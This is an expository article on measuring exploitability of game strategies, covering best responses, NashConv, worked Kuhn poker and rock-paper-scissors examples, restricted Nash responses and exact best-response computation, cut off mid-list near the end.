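# Exploitability and best-response attacks: measuring how vulnerable a strategy is

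## Best responses, equilibria and the definition of exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is the gap between the best result a player could have guaranteed and the result the strategy gets against an opponent who knows it and responds as well as possible. The measure comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each party's result depends partly on what the others do. Researchers who build game-playing programs use it to judge a program against the most damaging possible opponent, whereas a tournament tests the program only against the opponents who entered. Most of the work on measuring exploitability concerns poker, but researchers have also attacked Go programs in this way and applied the same reasoning to security problems.

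### Games, best responses and the value of a game

A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each of them, and a numerical payoff, such as chips won or lost, for each player at every possible outcome. A strategy gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. Machine-learning researchers call this a "policy". A strategy is pure if it never randomises and mixed if it leaves some choices to chance, in which case its payoff is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so when the first player uses strategy x and the second uses strategy y, the first receives u(x, y) and the second receives −u(x, y).

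A best response to a fixed strategy is a strategy that earns the most possible against it. There may be several, and at least one is pure, because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, and an average never exceeds its largest term. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

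To see what a player can guarantee, suppose that the first player must announce a strategy and that the second player then picks a best response to it. Now reverse the order, so that the second player announces. Announcing first is never an advantage, so the first player does at least as well under the second arrangement. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game the order makes no difference, provided that the players may use mixed strategies:

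max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ] = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee. The second player can guarantee −v. Rock-paper-scissors, scored 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, shows why the theorem needs mixed strategies. A player who must announce a pure choice always loses, so the left side of the equation would be −1 and the right side 1, whereas with mixed strategies both sides are 0.

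Two-player zero-sum games have further properties that make a worst-case measure simple. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, lists three: the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee the value, any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. None of these properties holds in general when the players' interests partly coincide. In his example, the "battle of the sexes", two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or the football. The game has three equilibria, with payoffs of 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and two thirds each, so there is no single value from which to measure a shortfall.

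### Exploitability of a single strategy

A strategy's guaranteed payoff is its average payoff against its worst-case opponent. In a zero-sum game, that opponent plays a best response, because maximizing its own payoff minimizes the other player's. Exploitability is the value of the game minus the guaranteed payoff. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) define it this way for poker in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the same quantity from the attacker's side, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the strategy guarantees the value of the game.

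Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to scissors in a quarter, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. The table gives the same calculation for each pure reply and for two other strategies.

| Strategy under test | Opponent's average gain from always rock | From always paper | From always scissors | Exploitability |
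|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rock, a quarter each paper and scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the value of the game is 0, the exploitability is the largest gain among the three replies. Against a player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, always-paper gains r − s, always-scissors gains p − r, and always-rock gains s − p. These three numbers add to zero, so the largest is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Uniform play is therefore the only strategy in this game with an exploitability of zero.

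Exploitability measures how well a strategy is protected against its most damaging opponent, not how much it profits from weak ones. Against an opponent who always plays rock, uniform play wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest, for an average of 0, while always playing paper would win every round. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices the habit can switch to scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), a study of programs that adapt to their opponents, notes that a best response can itself become highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent.

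### Gains from deviating, and NashConv

Many papers measure how much each player in a strategy profile (one strategy for each player) could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. The sum of these gains over all players is called NashConv. It is zero exactly when the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game NashConv equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, and the proof takes a few lines. Write b₁(y) for the most that the first player can win against y, and b₂(x) for the most that the second player can win against x. The guaranteed payoff of x is then −b₂(x), and the guaranteed payoff of y is −b₁(y). The exploitabilities are:

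- for x: v − (−b₂(x)) = b₂(x) + v
- for y: −v − (−b₁(y)) = b₁(y) − v

They add up to b₁(y) + b₂(x), since v cancels. The gains from deviating are:

- for the first player: b₁(y) − u(x, y)
- for the second player: b₂(x) + u(x, y)

These gains also add up to b₁(y) + b₂(x), since u(x, y) cancels. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) uses the same identity to rewrite the sum of the gains as the sum of each player's shortfall from the game value.

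The two sums are equal even when their individual terms differ. Suppose the half-rock player meets an opponent who always plays paper. The half-rock player loses 0.25 per round on average and could win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 1.25. The paper player is already playing a best response, so it can gain nothing. The half-rock strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. Both pairs of numbers add up to 1.25, but the half-rock player's gain of 1.25 is a poor measure of how vulnerable its own strategy is, because a player's opportunity to gain mostly reflects the weakness of the other player's strategy.

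The identity is useful because v drops out. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that finding the value of a game is in general as hard as solving it. Computing NashConv takes only two best responses. (The last line of their printed derivation lacks a minus sign; the quantities to add are the attackers' winnings.) Poker players alternate seats, and a program needs a strategy for each. The advantage of one seat cancels the disadvantage of the other, so a pair of hands, one played from each seat, has a value of zero. Johanson and colleagues therefore define the exploitability of a whole poker program as the average of what a best response wins against it from the two seats, which is half of NashConv.

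Authors do not agree on which of these quantities to call exploitability. If the half-rock player meets someone who always plays rock, the two players' possible gains are 1 and 0.25, and the published conventions give different figures for this one pair:

- NashConv is 1.25. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) uses the word "exploitability" for this sum.
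- The average over the players is 0.625. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, the description of a widely used software library for research on games, use "exploitability" for the average, as do Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).
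- The largest single gain is 1, and this is the meaning in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).
- The exploitability of the half-rock strategy alone is 0.25.

Comparing figures from two papers requires checking their definitions and units. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce earlier results, notes that the original papers may give exploitability or NashConv, sometimes in thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets in poker). The report uses a single definition throughout. Scoring conventions also matter. If a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0, the two players' scores add up to 1 instead of 0. Lanctot and colleagues subtract this constant from the sum of the best-response values before halving it, because otherwise a perfect pair of strategies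 would appear to have an exploitability of 0.5.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the gains from deviating still measure the distance from equilibrium, but they no longer measure how much a player can lose. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each. If one defects, that player's payoff rises by 2 to 5, while the other's falls by 3 to 0. With three or more players, several opponents might also change strategy together, but NashConv counts only the gains from one player changing at a time. Li and colleagues report exploitability for three-player and four-player poker variants, where a figure near zero means that no single player can gain much by deviating, but does not guarantee any player a minimum payoff.

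### Games with hidden information

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one simultaneous choice, but most games of interest have a sequence of moves, and in many of them each player knows something the other does not. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree. Each branch is an action by a player or by chance, such as dealing a card, and each path from the root is a history of everything that has happened so far, including the hidden cards. An information set groups the histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing an action. A policy assigns probabilities to actions at each information set rather than at each history, because players cannot act on differences they cannot see.

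Kuhn poker is the smallest standard example. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player may check or bet one chip. If the first player bets, the second player folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second player may also check, and the higher card wins the pot, or may bet, and the first player folds or calls. A second player who holds the queen and faces a bet cannot tell whether the first player has the jack or the king, so the histories with those two deals belong to one information set. By Garrido-Merchán's count, each player has six information sets with two actions at each, which gives 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies, while a policy needs only six probabilities, one for each information set.

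The value of Kuhn poker to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand. A first player who loses 1/18 per hand against the best opponent therefore has an exploitability of zero, because no strategy for that seat guarantees more. The second player's equilibrium policy is to always bet or call with the king, call a bet with the queen one time in three, bluff with the jack one time in three after a check, and otherwise check or fold. The first player has a family of equilibrium policies, which differ in how often they bluff with the jack and bet with the king.

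Simultaneous choices fit into the same framework. Lanctot and colleagues recast rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the first player writes a choice on paper and lays it face down, and then the second player chooses. The second player has one information set containing three histories.

The literature on exploitability often assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets an earlier observation or action. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that it makes no difference whether such a player randomises once, over complete plans for the game, or separately at each decision. The player's strategy can therefore be written, without loss of generality, as a table of action probabilities for each information set.

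### From two players to one

Finding a best response is simpler than finding an equilibrium, where two players must each anticipate the other. Once the policy under test (the victim's) is fixed, its choices have set probabilities, just as the cards do, so the adversary plays against chance alone.

For example, suppose that in Kuhn poker the second player always calls a bet with the king and calls with the queen with probability c, and that the first player knows this. If the first player holds the jack, the second player is equally likely to have the queen or the king. A bet by the first player loses 2 chips if the second player calls and wins 1 if the second player folds, so its average result is −0.5 − 1.5c. Checking loses at least 1 chip. Bluffing is therefore better whenever c is below one third, and at exactly one third, the equilibrium rate, the first player is indifferent between bluffing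 and checking. Because the first player knows c, it enters the calculation in the same way as the odds of the deal.

A second player who always folds the queen to a bet, and otherwise follows the equilibrium policy, has an exploitability of 1/6 of a chip per hand, because bluffing with the jack improves the first player's average result by half a chip, and the first player is dealt the jack in one hand in three. But one of the first player's equilibrium policies never makes an opening bet, so against it the second player never faces the decision and the mistake loses no chips. Since a strong opponent may not expose a weakness, the definition requires a best response to the particular policy being measured.

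Garrido-Merchán proves the reduction in general form. When the adversary takes action a in state s, the probability that the game moves to state s′ is the average, over the victim's possible actions, of the probability that the two actions together lead to s′, weighted by how likely the victim is to take each action in s. The adversary's rewards are averaged in the same way. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker in an environment with chance events, and its optimal policy is a best response. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes the same step as absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment. Where cards are hidden, the adversary's problem is a decision process with incomplete observation, in which the adversary infers what the victim may be holding from how the victim has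 played. Methods for solving or learning one-player problems then apply to the attack, including the tree calculations and trained adversaries described in later sections.

The reduction to a one-player problem requires the victim's policy to stay fixed. If the victim is still learning, the probabilities shift while the adversary is working, and an exploitability figure for today's version may not hold for tomorrow's. If the victim's choices depend on earlier play, the reduction still works as long as the state includes what the victim remembers, but the problem may become much harder. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) constructs games with only two states and two actions per player in which an efficient method for learning best responses to such victims would also solve "parity with noise", a problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. This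 difficulty does not arise when the victim reacts only to the current state.

### Three different worst cases

A policy's exact exploitability in a specified game is the furthest that any adversary playing by the rules can push the policy's average payoff below the game value. This limit applies only to the average, so a single session of poker can still go much worse.

The average winnings of the best attack found so far are only a lower bound on what a best response would win. A tester who tried only rock and scissors against the half-rock player would find average gains of 0 and −0.25, and might conclude that the policy was safe, even though always playing paper wins 0.25 on average. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* reports an approximate NashConv from adversaries trained on a limited budget, and concludes that limited search and sampling noise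 prevent this result from certifying that the players are near an equilibrium. Noise also affects the lower bound, because a modest win over a few games may be luck.

Exploitability measures the worst case under the rules of the game being analysed, but real opponents may be able to do things those rules leave out. Garrido-Merchán advises anyone choosing a training method to ask who observes what, and who the other agents are, in the deployment rather than in the simulator. The same advice applies to measuring exploitability. In Kuhn poker, for example, the second player's equilibrium policy has zero exploitability and wins at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against anyone who plays by the rules. The same policy loses a third of a chip per hand against a first player who can see the second player's card.

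## Choosing what to measure: worst-case loss and playing strength

Measuring exploitability requires deciding whose loss to report, in what unit, and how much the attacker knows about the strategy. Worst-case loss may not be the right measure, because a program with a poor worst case can still beat most opponents it meets.

### Seats, units and reference points

The right measure depends on how people will use the strategy. In a security problem where the defender never changes places with the attacker, only the defender's own exploitability matters. A poker program alternates seats, so its worst-case loss per hand is the average over the two seats. NashConv, the sum over both players, suits research on methods for finding equilibria, where the aim is to bring a pair of strategies as close to equilibrium as possible. Suppose a Kuhn poker program plays perfectly in the first seat but always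 folds the queen to a bet in the second, a mistake that can cost 1/6 of a chip per hand. Its NashConv is 1/6 and its average exploitability is 1/12. If the attacker can choose the seat, the program's worst-case loss is 1/6 of a chip per hand, twice the average.

Poker researchers express winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), so the figures do not depend on the stakes. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) uses thousandths of a small bet instead, but in limit hold'em the small bet equals the big blind, so the numbers are interchangeable. Papers on Leduc hold'em, a standard test game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds, may use chips, bets or big blinds per hand.

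A few deliberately bad strategies give reference points for exploitability. In heads-up (two-player) limit Texas hold'em, a player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 750 mbb/g. A program with an exploitability above 750 would therefore lose less against its worst opponent by folding every hand. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues calculated that exploitability is about 1,163 mbb/g for always calling, 2,407 for calling or raising with equal probability, and 3,698 for always raising. They also cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

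In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) treat the game as "essentially solved" once exploitability falls below 1 mbb/g, a thousandth of a big blind per game. They imagine someone playing a perfect best response at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of 5/√61,000,000, or about 0.00064 big blinds. Multiplying by 1.64, for 95% confidence, gives roughly 1 mbb/g. A strategy with a lower exploitability has at least a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead of this opponent after a lifetime of play.

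The same noise makes small differences hard to detect in a match. Johanson and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a player who is 10 mbb/g better than another needs more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. An exact exploitability calculation has no sampling noise.

### What the attacker knows

The definition of exploitability assumes that the attacker knows the probability of the strategy's every action in every situation, though not the hidden cards or the outcome of each random choice. Many real attackers see only the strategy's moves, and some first encounter it during the match. In *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) argue that in a large game an opponent is unlikely to have the resources to compute a best response during play, even with full access to the strategy. Finding a best response is even harder for an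 opponent who has to learn the strategy from its moves.

An attacker who can watch for long enough can still find large weaknesses. In their 2007 experiments, Johanson and colleagues typically had each target program play 5 million hands against a crude opponent that called and raised with equal probability. They counted how often the program chose each action in each situation of a simplified version of the game, then computed a best response to those frequencies. This attack won 137 mbb/g from PsOpti4, one of the earliest successful near-equilibrium programs, whereas the best earlier attack had won 75. The crude opponent's random play helped because it led the target through a wide range of betting sequences. They needed considerably more hands when they watched a target play against itself or against near-equilibrium programs.

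Within a single match, evidence accumulates slowly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, estimate that it takes on the order of 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%. In Leduc hold'em, 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each category of situation. They tested their program against twelve opponents whose errors were small and spread over the whole game. It found enough evidence to act against one of them within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

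Exploitability is an upper limit on what these less informed attackers can gain on average in the same game, but they may gain much less. The least exploitable competition program that Johanson and colleagues measured in 2011 lost 135 mbb/g to a best response, and they thought an adversary who did not know the complete strategy beforehand was unlikely to be able to win that much. The gap between exploitability and what such an attacker can win depends on secrecy, so it shrinks if the strategy leaks or the attacker can play many practice games against it.

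### When exploitability and match results disagree

The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranks programs by having them play each other. With the developers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. The next section describes their method. The table lists each program's exploitability and its result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant.

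| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g, with 95% confidence interval) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Johanson and colleagues describe the first five programs as similar in the tournament, yet their exploitability ranges from 135 to 318 mbb/g. GS6.IRO fits the description least well, since it lost 37 mbb/g to Rockhopper. Rockhopper finished ahead of three programs that were less exploitable. PULPO, at 399 mbb/g, lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/g and won the event for total winnings against the whole field. Unlike the others, PULPO did not try to approximate an equilibrium and instead used a pure strategy, which gave up some worst-case protection for better results against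 weak opponents.

Davis and colleagues cite further evidence from Leduc hold'em, where Kevin Waugh played every pair of strategies in a pool against each other. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when he ranked the strategies by total winnings, and 0.30 when he ranked them by repeatedly eliminating the one with the worst results.

A match can also hide a severe weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc player with a standard learning algorithm, and it was slightly more exploitable than a player who acts at random. A near-equilibrium program, which does not adjust to its opponent, won 0.72 per hand from it, only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

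Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found that two programs for *Legends of Code and Magic*, a card game designed for AI competitions, could be almost even in matches against each other yet differ widely in vulnerability. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves with a neural network, without searching ahead. Rubin's program considers plans for a whole turn, samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards, and picks the plan with the best average outcome. In one configuration it won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching program. Because the two sides had identical decks and took turns going first, a perfect player would win at least half its games against any attacker, so ByteRL's exploitability is at least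 about 40 percentage points.

The size of the gap between the two programs is less certain. Rubin ran only one attack per program and did not attack the configuration that had roughly matched ByteRL, winning 51.35% of 10,000 games against it. The configuration that faced the attacker sampled 16 possible versions of the hidden cards instead of 64, and it knew the opponent's deck list. Another configuration that sampled 64 versions and also knew the list lost 69.3% of its games to the attacker, 21 percentage points fewer than ByteRL did. The competition's official referee software ran the 10,000 games against ByteRL under its usual time limit, but Rubin's program used more memory than the competition allows.

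Even strategies with zero exploitability can differ in strength. In Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium strategies bluff with the jack with probability b, between 0 and 1/3, and bet the king three times as often. Against a best response, they all lose 1/18 of a chip per hand. Suppose the second player folds to every bet, even with the king, but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. A bluff with the jack against the king now wins 1 chip instead of losing 2. This deal occurs one time in six, so it adds 3b/6 to the first player's average result. The second player's folds with the queen don't change the average, because the first player's gains with the jack cancel the losses with the king. The average is therefore −1/18 + b/2. The equilibrium strategy that never bluffs still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, while the one that bluffs with the jack a third of the time wins 1/9.

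In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026), Leal found the same pattern in trained Kuhn poker strategies. Leal steered the training towards nine bluffing rates. The strategies' worst-case results differed by only 0.00014 of a chip, which is within the error of the training, but their results against a fixed opponent who folds too often changed steadily with the bluffing rate. A designer who expects a particular kind of weak opponent can therefore choose the equilibrium that does best against it without increasing the worst-case loss.

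### Saturation in deterministic games

Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who loses to one line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. A deterministic program always makes the same move in the same position, so an attacker who knows a line that beats it can repeat that line in every game, and the program's guaranteed score is zero. If perfect play leads to a draw and a draw scores half a point, a deterministic program's exploitability is 0 or 0.5 with either colour. Almost any program with a flaw gets the maximum, so exploitability can't be used to rank them.

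Chance and hidden information let exploitability take a wider range of values. A poker player who has found an opponent's weakness must still wait for the right cards, so the opponent's average loss depends on how often the situation arises and how much they lose each time. Randomising moves has a similar effect in chess. If an attacker can reach the losing line in only one game out of ten and can at best draw the others, the program's exploitability falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

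Davis and colleagues describe a related problem that also affects games with hidden information. One strategy may lose the maximum amount whenever the opponent makes a particular opening move, while another loses the same amount only if the opponent follows one particular plan for the whole game. Both are equally exploitable, but an opponent would find the first strategy's weakness much sooner. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training an adversary needs to find an exploit.

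### Measuring against weaker attackers

Davis and colleagues propose testing a strategy against several attackers of increasing strength. They define a response function f, which maps the strategy under test, σ, to the attacker's strategy. The test score is the payoff u(σ, f(σ)). If f returns a best response, the score is the guaranteed payoff. If f returns the same strategy whatever σ is, the score is a match result against a fixed opponent. Most useful attackers lie between these extremes. A tester needs more than one attacker to distinguish strategies of different quality, because a weak attacker may fail against two good strategies and a strong one may win the maximum from two poor ones.

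The score has a useful guarantee if an attacker who responds to the true strategy σ always does at least as well as one who responds to a mistaken guess σ′. In a zero-sum game, this means that u(σ, f(σ)) ≤ u(σ, f(σ′)), so the score is a lower bound on what σ earns against any opponent who uses f, even one who has misjudged σ. Davis and colleagues call such a function a "pretty-good response". One example is a function that picks the best reply from a limited set of strategies. Davis and colleagues also prove that, for any such f, a designer can find the highest-scoring strategy by having a standard learning algorithm play repeatedly against f's responses and averaging the strategies it produces.

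Davis and colleagues tested the approach in Leduc hold'em with UCT, a search method that learns a reply by playing sample games against its target. With no samples, UCT plays at random, and as the number of samples grows, its reply approaches a best response. They trained strategies to do well against UCT with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, and compared them with a near-equilibrium strategy. Each trained strategy did better than the near-equilibrium one against UCT attackers that used no more samples than the attacker it was trained against, and it lost only a little when it played the near-equilibrium strategy. But the trained strategies were highly exploitable, and UCT attackers with many more samples beat them. UCT does not satisfy the pretty-good condition either, so the guarantee does not cover these scores.

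When a tester replaces the best response with a weaker attacker, the score depends on which attacker the tester chose, and a good score does not limit how much the strategy could lose to a stronger one. Exploitability is still the measure to use when the attacker's ability is unknown.

### Trading some exploitability for profit

A player who wants to profit from weak opponents could compute a best response to a model of each one. Johanson and colleagues tried this in 2007 with seven poker programs and found the responses brittle. One program, A60, was so weak that the response designed for it won 2,170 mbb/g, almost three times what a player loses by always folding. Yet all six responses designed for the other programs lost to A60.

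The restricted Nash response is a compromise between an equilibrium strategy and a best response to a model of the opponent. It is the player's equilibrium strategy in a modified game, where a hidden random draw at the start of each hand forces the opponent to play the modelled strategy with probability p. Otherwise, the opponent can play anything. At p = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In between, the player profits from the modelled weaknesses while guarding against an opponent who tries to exploit the player's own.

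For any p above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted response does. Let ε be the restricted response's exploitability, g its payoff against the model, and v the game value. The opponent plays the model with probability p and a best response otherwise, so the restricted response earns p·g + (1 − p)(v − ε) on average. Against the same opponent, another strategy with exploitability of at most ε and payoff g′ against the model would earn at least p·g′ + (1 − p)(v − ε). This cannot be more than the restricted response earns, because the restricted response is optimal against that opponent, so g′ cannot exceed g.

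The same expression limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy would earn at least v in the modified game, so the restricted response must too:

p·g + (1 − p)(v − ε) ≥ v, and therefore ε ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × (g − v)

At p = 0.5, the exploitability cannot exceed the gain over the game value. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that a version for larger games, which looks only a limited distance ahead, was rarely exploitable by even a tenth of this limit in Leduc hold'em. But when the opponent was close to optimal, this version's exploitability could exceed the gain.

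For their tests, Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb/g in the model game. The table gives their results in full Texas hold'em for three of the seven targets. The averages cover all seven targets and a near-equilibrium program, which itself averaged 56 mbb/g.

| Target | Near-equilibrium program's winnings from the target (mbb/g) | Restricted response: winnings from the target | Restricted response: average over all programs | Approximate best response: winnings from the target | Approximate best response: average over all programs |
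|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 43 | 137 | −129 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 46 | 1,048 | −148 |
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 78 | 2,170 | −142 |

The restricted responses won two to seven times as much from their targets as the near-equilibrium program did, without the heavy losses that the best responses suffered against other opponents. But the exploitability limit of 100 mbb/g applied only to the simplified model game, and exploitability in the full game may have been higher.

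Li and Huang add an exploitability check before play. Their program records how often the opponent takes each action, and treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence clearly shows that it differs from equilibrium play. It then computes a restricted response and measures its exploitability with an exact best-response calculation. If the result exceeds a preset limit, the program discards the response and tries a lower p. An error in the opponent model can reduce the program's profit, but it cannot push the exploitability above the limit.

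With a perfect model of one opponent that deviated strongly from equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, a restricted response at p = 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable. When the program had to learn from play, it gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand against 24 opponents, compared with 1.169 for a best response with perfect knowledge of each opponent. Its exploitability never exceeded the budget of 0.15. A simpler program, which played a best response to the same model half the time and an equilibrium strategy otherwise, gained 0.227 but reached an exploitability of 2.04, 13.6 times the budget. Li and Huang also audited 36,000 hands in three small games against opponents that adapted to the program or changed their play partway through. The expected loss never exceeded the certified limit by more than the solver's numerical tolerance. The method needs an exact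 best response to every candidate, which took about 3 milliseconds in Leduc but is much harder to compute in large games.

Testing such a program against an equilibrium player is no substitute for this check, because an equilibrium player does not target the program's mistakes. *StratFormer*, whose program learns to recognise and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em, reports an average gain of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play against weak opponents. Against an equilibrium opponent, the program did 0.050 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play. An opponent who targeted its mistakes might win far more.

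### More than two players, or payoffs that are not zero-sum

With three or more players, a NashConv near zero no longer guarantees any player a minimum payoff. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) presents strategies for three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. No player could gain more than 0.0016 per hand by deviating alone, but a player could still lose much more than that if the other two both changed strategy.

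A three-player game shows how a strategy can lose to cooperating opponents even when NashConv is zero. Each player shows heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one chip. If all three choose at random, everyone breaks even on average and no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so NashConv is zero. But suppose two of them agree to always show heads. The third player, still choosing at random, differs from them in half the rounds on average and pays 2 chips each time, for an average loss of 1 chip per round.

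A tester can measure the risk of collusion by treating the colluding players as a single adversary. If the payoffs still sum to zero, the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game, but with a different value. In the coin game, two partners who secretly agree on heads or tails at random before each round can hold the third player to −1 whatever that player does. Random play guarantees the third player −1, so its exploitability against the pair is zero. In poker, the tester must also decide whether the partners can see each other's cards. If they cannot, the combined adversary knows only one hand when one partner acts and only the other hand when the other partner acts, so it lacks perfect recall. Davis and colleagues note that no efficient algorithm exists for computing a best response in games with imperfect recall.

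When the players' interests partly coincide, the tester has to specify what the opponent wants. A best response maximises the opponent's own payoff, which need not hurt the player under test. In the battle of the sexes, if the player who prefers opera always goes to the opera, a partner who plays a best response goes too, and the player gets 2, the highest possible payoff. A hostile partner would go to the football alone, and both would get 0.

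## Computing an exact best response

A program can compute an exact best response to a fixed strategy by working backwards from the end of the game. The rules give the payoff at every ending, so the program can work out the best final decision, then the best decision before that, and so on back to the start. Hidden information complicates the calculation because the responding player has to make a single choice for all the situations they can't tell apart.

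### The tree walk

Johanson and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which visits each state of the game once:

1. Start at the root with a weight of 1 and follow every branch. Whenever chance or the fixed player acts, multiply the weight by the probability of that action. The responder's own actions leave the weight unchanged.
2. At each ending, multiply the responder's payoff by the weight, and add up the results for all the histories that the responder cannot tell apart.
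3. On the way back up, compare the totals for the available actions at each of the responder's information sets, and keep the action with the highest total.
4. Wherever chance or the fixed player acts, add up the totals of the branches.
5. The total at the root is the best response's average payoff.

Step 4 adds the totals instead of averaging them because the weights already contain the probabilities. The program doesn't need to compute each hidden card's probability at an information set, because that would only divide every action's total by the same number and wouldn't change which action has the largest total.

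The weights omit the responder's own actions because the responder is free to choose them. With perfect recall, all histories in an information set contain the same earlier actions by the responder, so the best choice there doesn't depend on how likely the responder was to reach it.

### Kuhn poker by hand

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets only with the king, checks with the queen or jack, and folds to any bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6, and the first player never randomises, so each history has weight 1/6 or 0. The table gives the second player's totals, in chips, at each of their six information sets.

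| Second player's card and first player's move | Weights of the first player's possible cards | Total for betting or calling | Total for checking or folding | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | Queen 1/6, king 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 (bet) |
| Queen, after a check | Jack 1/6, king 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 (either) |
| King, after a check | Jack 1/6, queen 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 (either) |
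| Jack, after a bet | Queen 0, king 1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 (fold) |
| Queen, after a bet | Jack 0, king 1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 (fold) |
| King, after a bet | Jack 0, queen 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (either) |

For example, a second player who holds the jack and sees a check must be facing the queen. Betting makes the first player fold and wins 1 chip, while checking loses 1 chip at the showdown. Multiplying these payoffs by the weight of 1/6 gives the two totals in the first row.

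The best totals add up to 1/3, so the second player can win 1/3 of a chip per hand by betting after every check and folding to every bet. The first player then earns −1/3, compared with a game value of −1/18, so the exploitability is −1/18 + 1/3 = 5/18 of a chip per hand.

This best response even folds the king to a bet. It loses nothing by doing so here, because the first player bets only with the king, so the second player never faces a bet while holding it. Against almost any other opponent, folding the king would be a serious mistake.

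### The error of seeing hidden cards

A common programming error is to let the responder choose an action separately for each history instead of once for each information set. If w(h) is the weight of history h, and q(h, a) is the responder's average payoff after taking action a there, the two calculations are:

- correct: max over a of [ sum over h of w(h) q(h, a) ]
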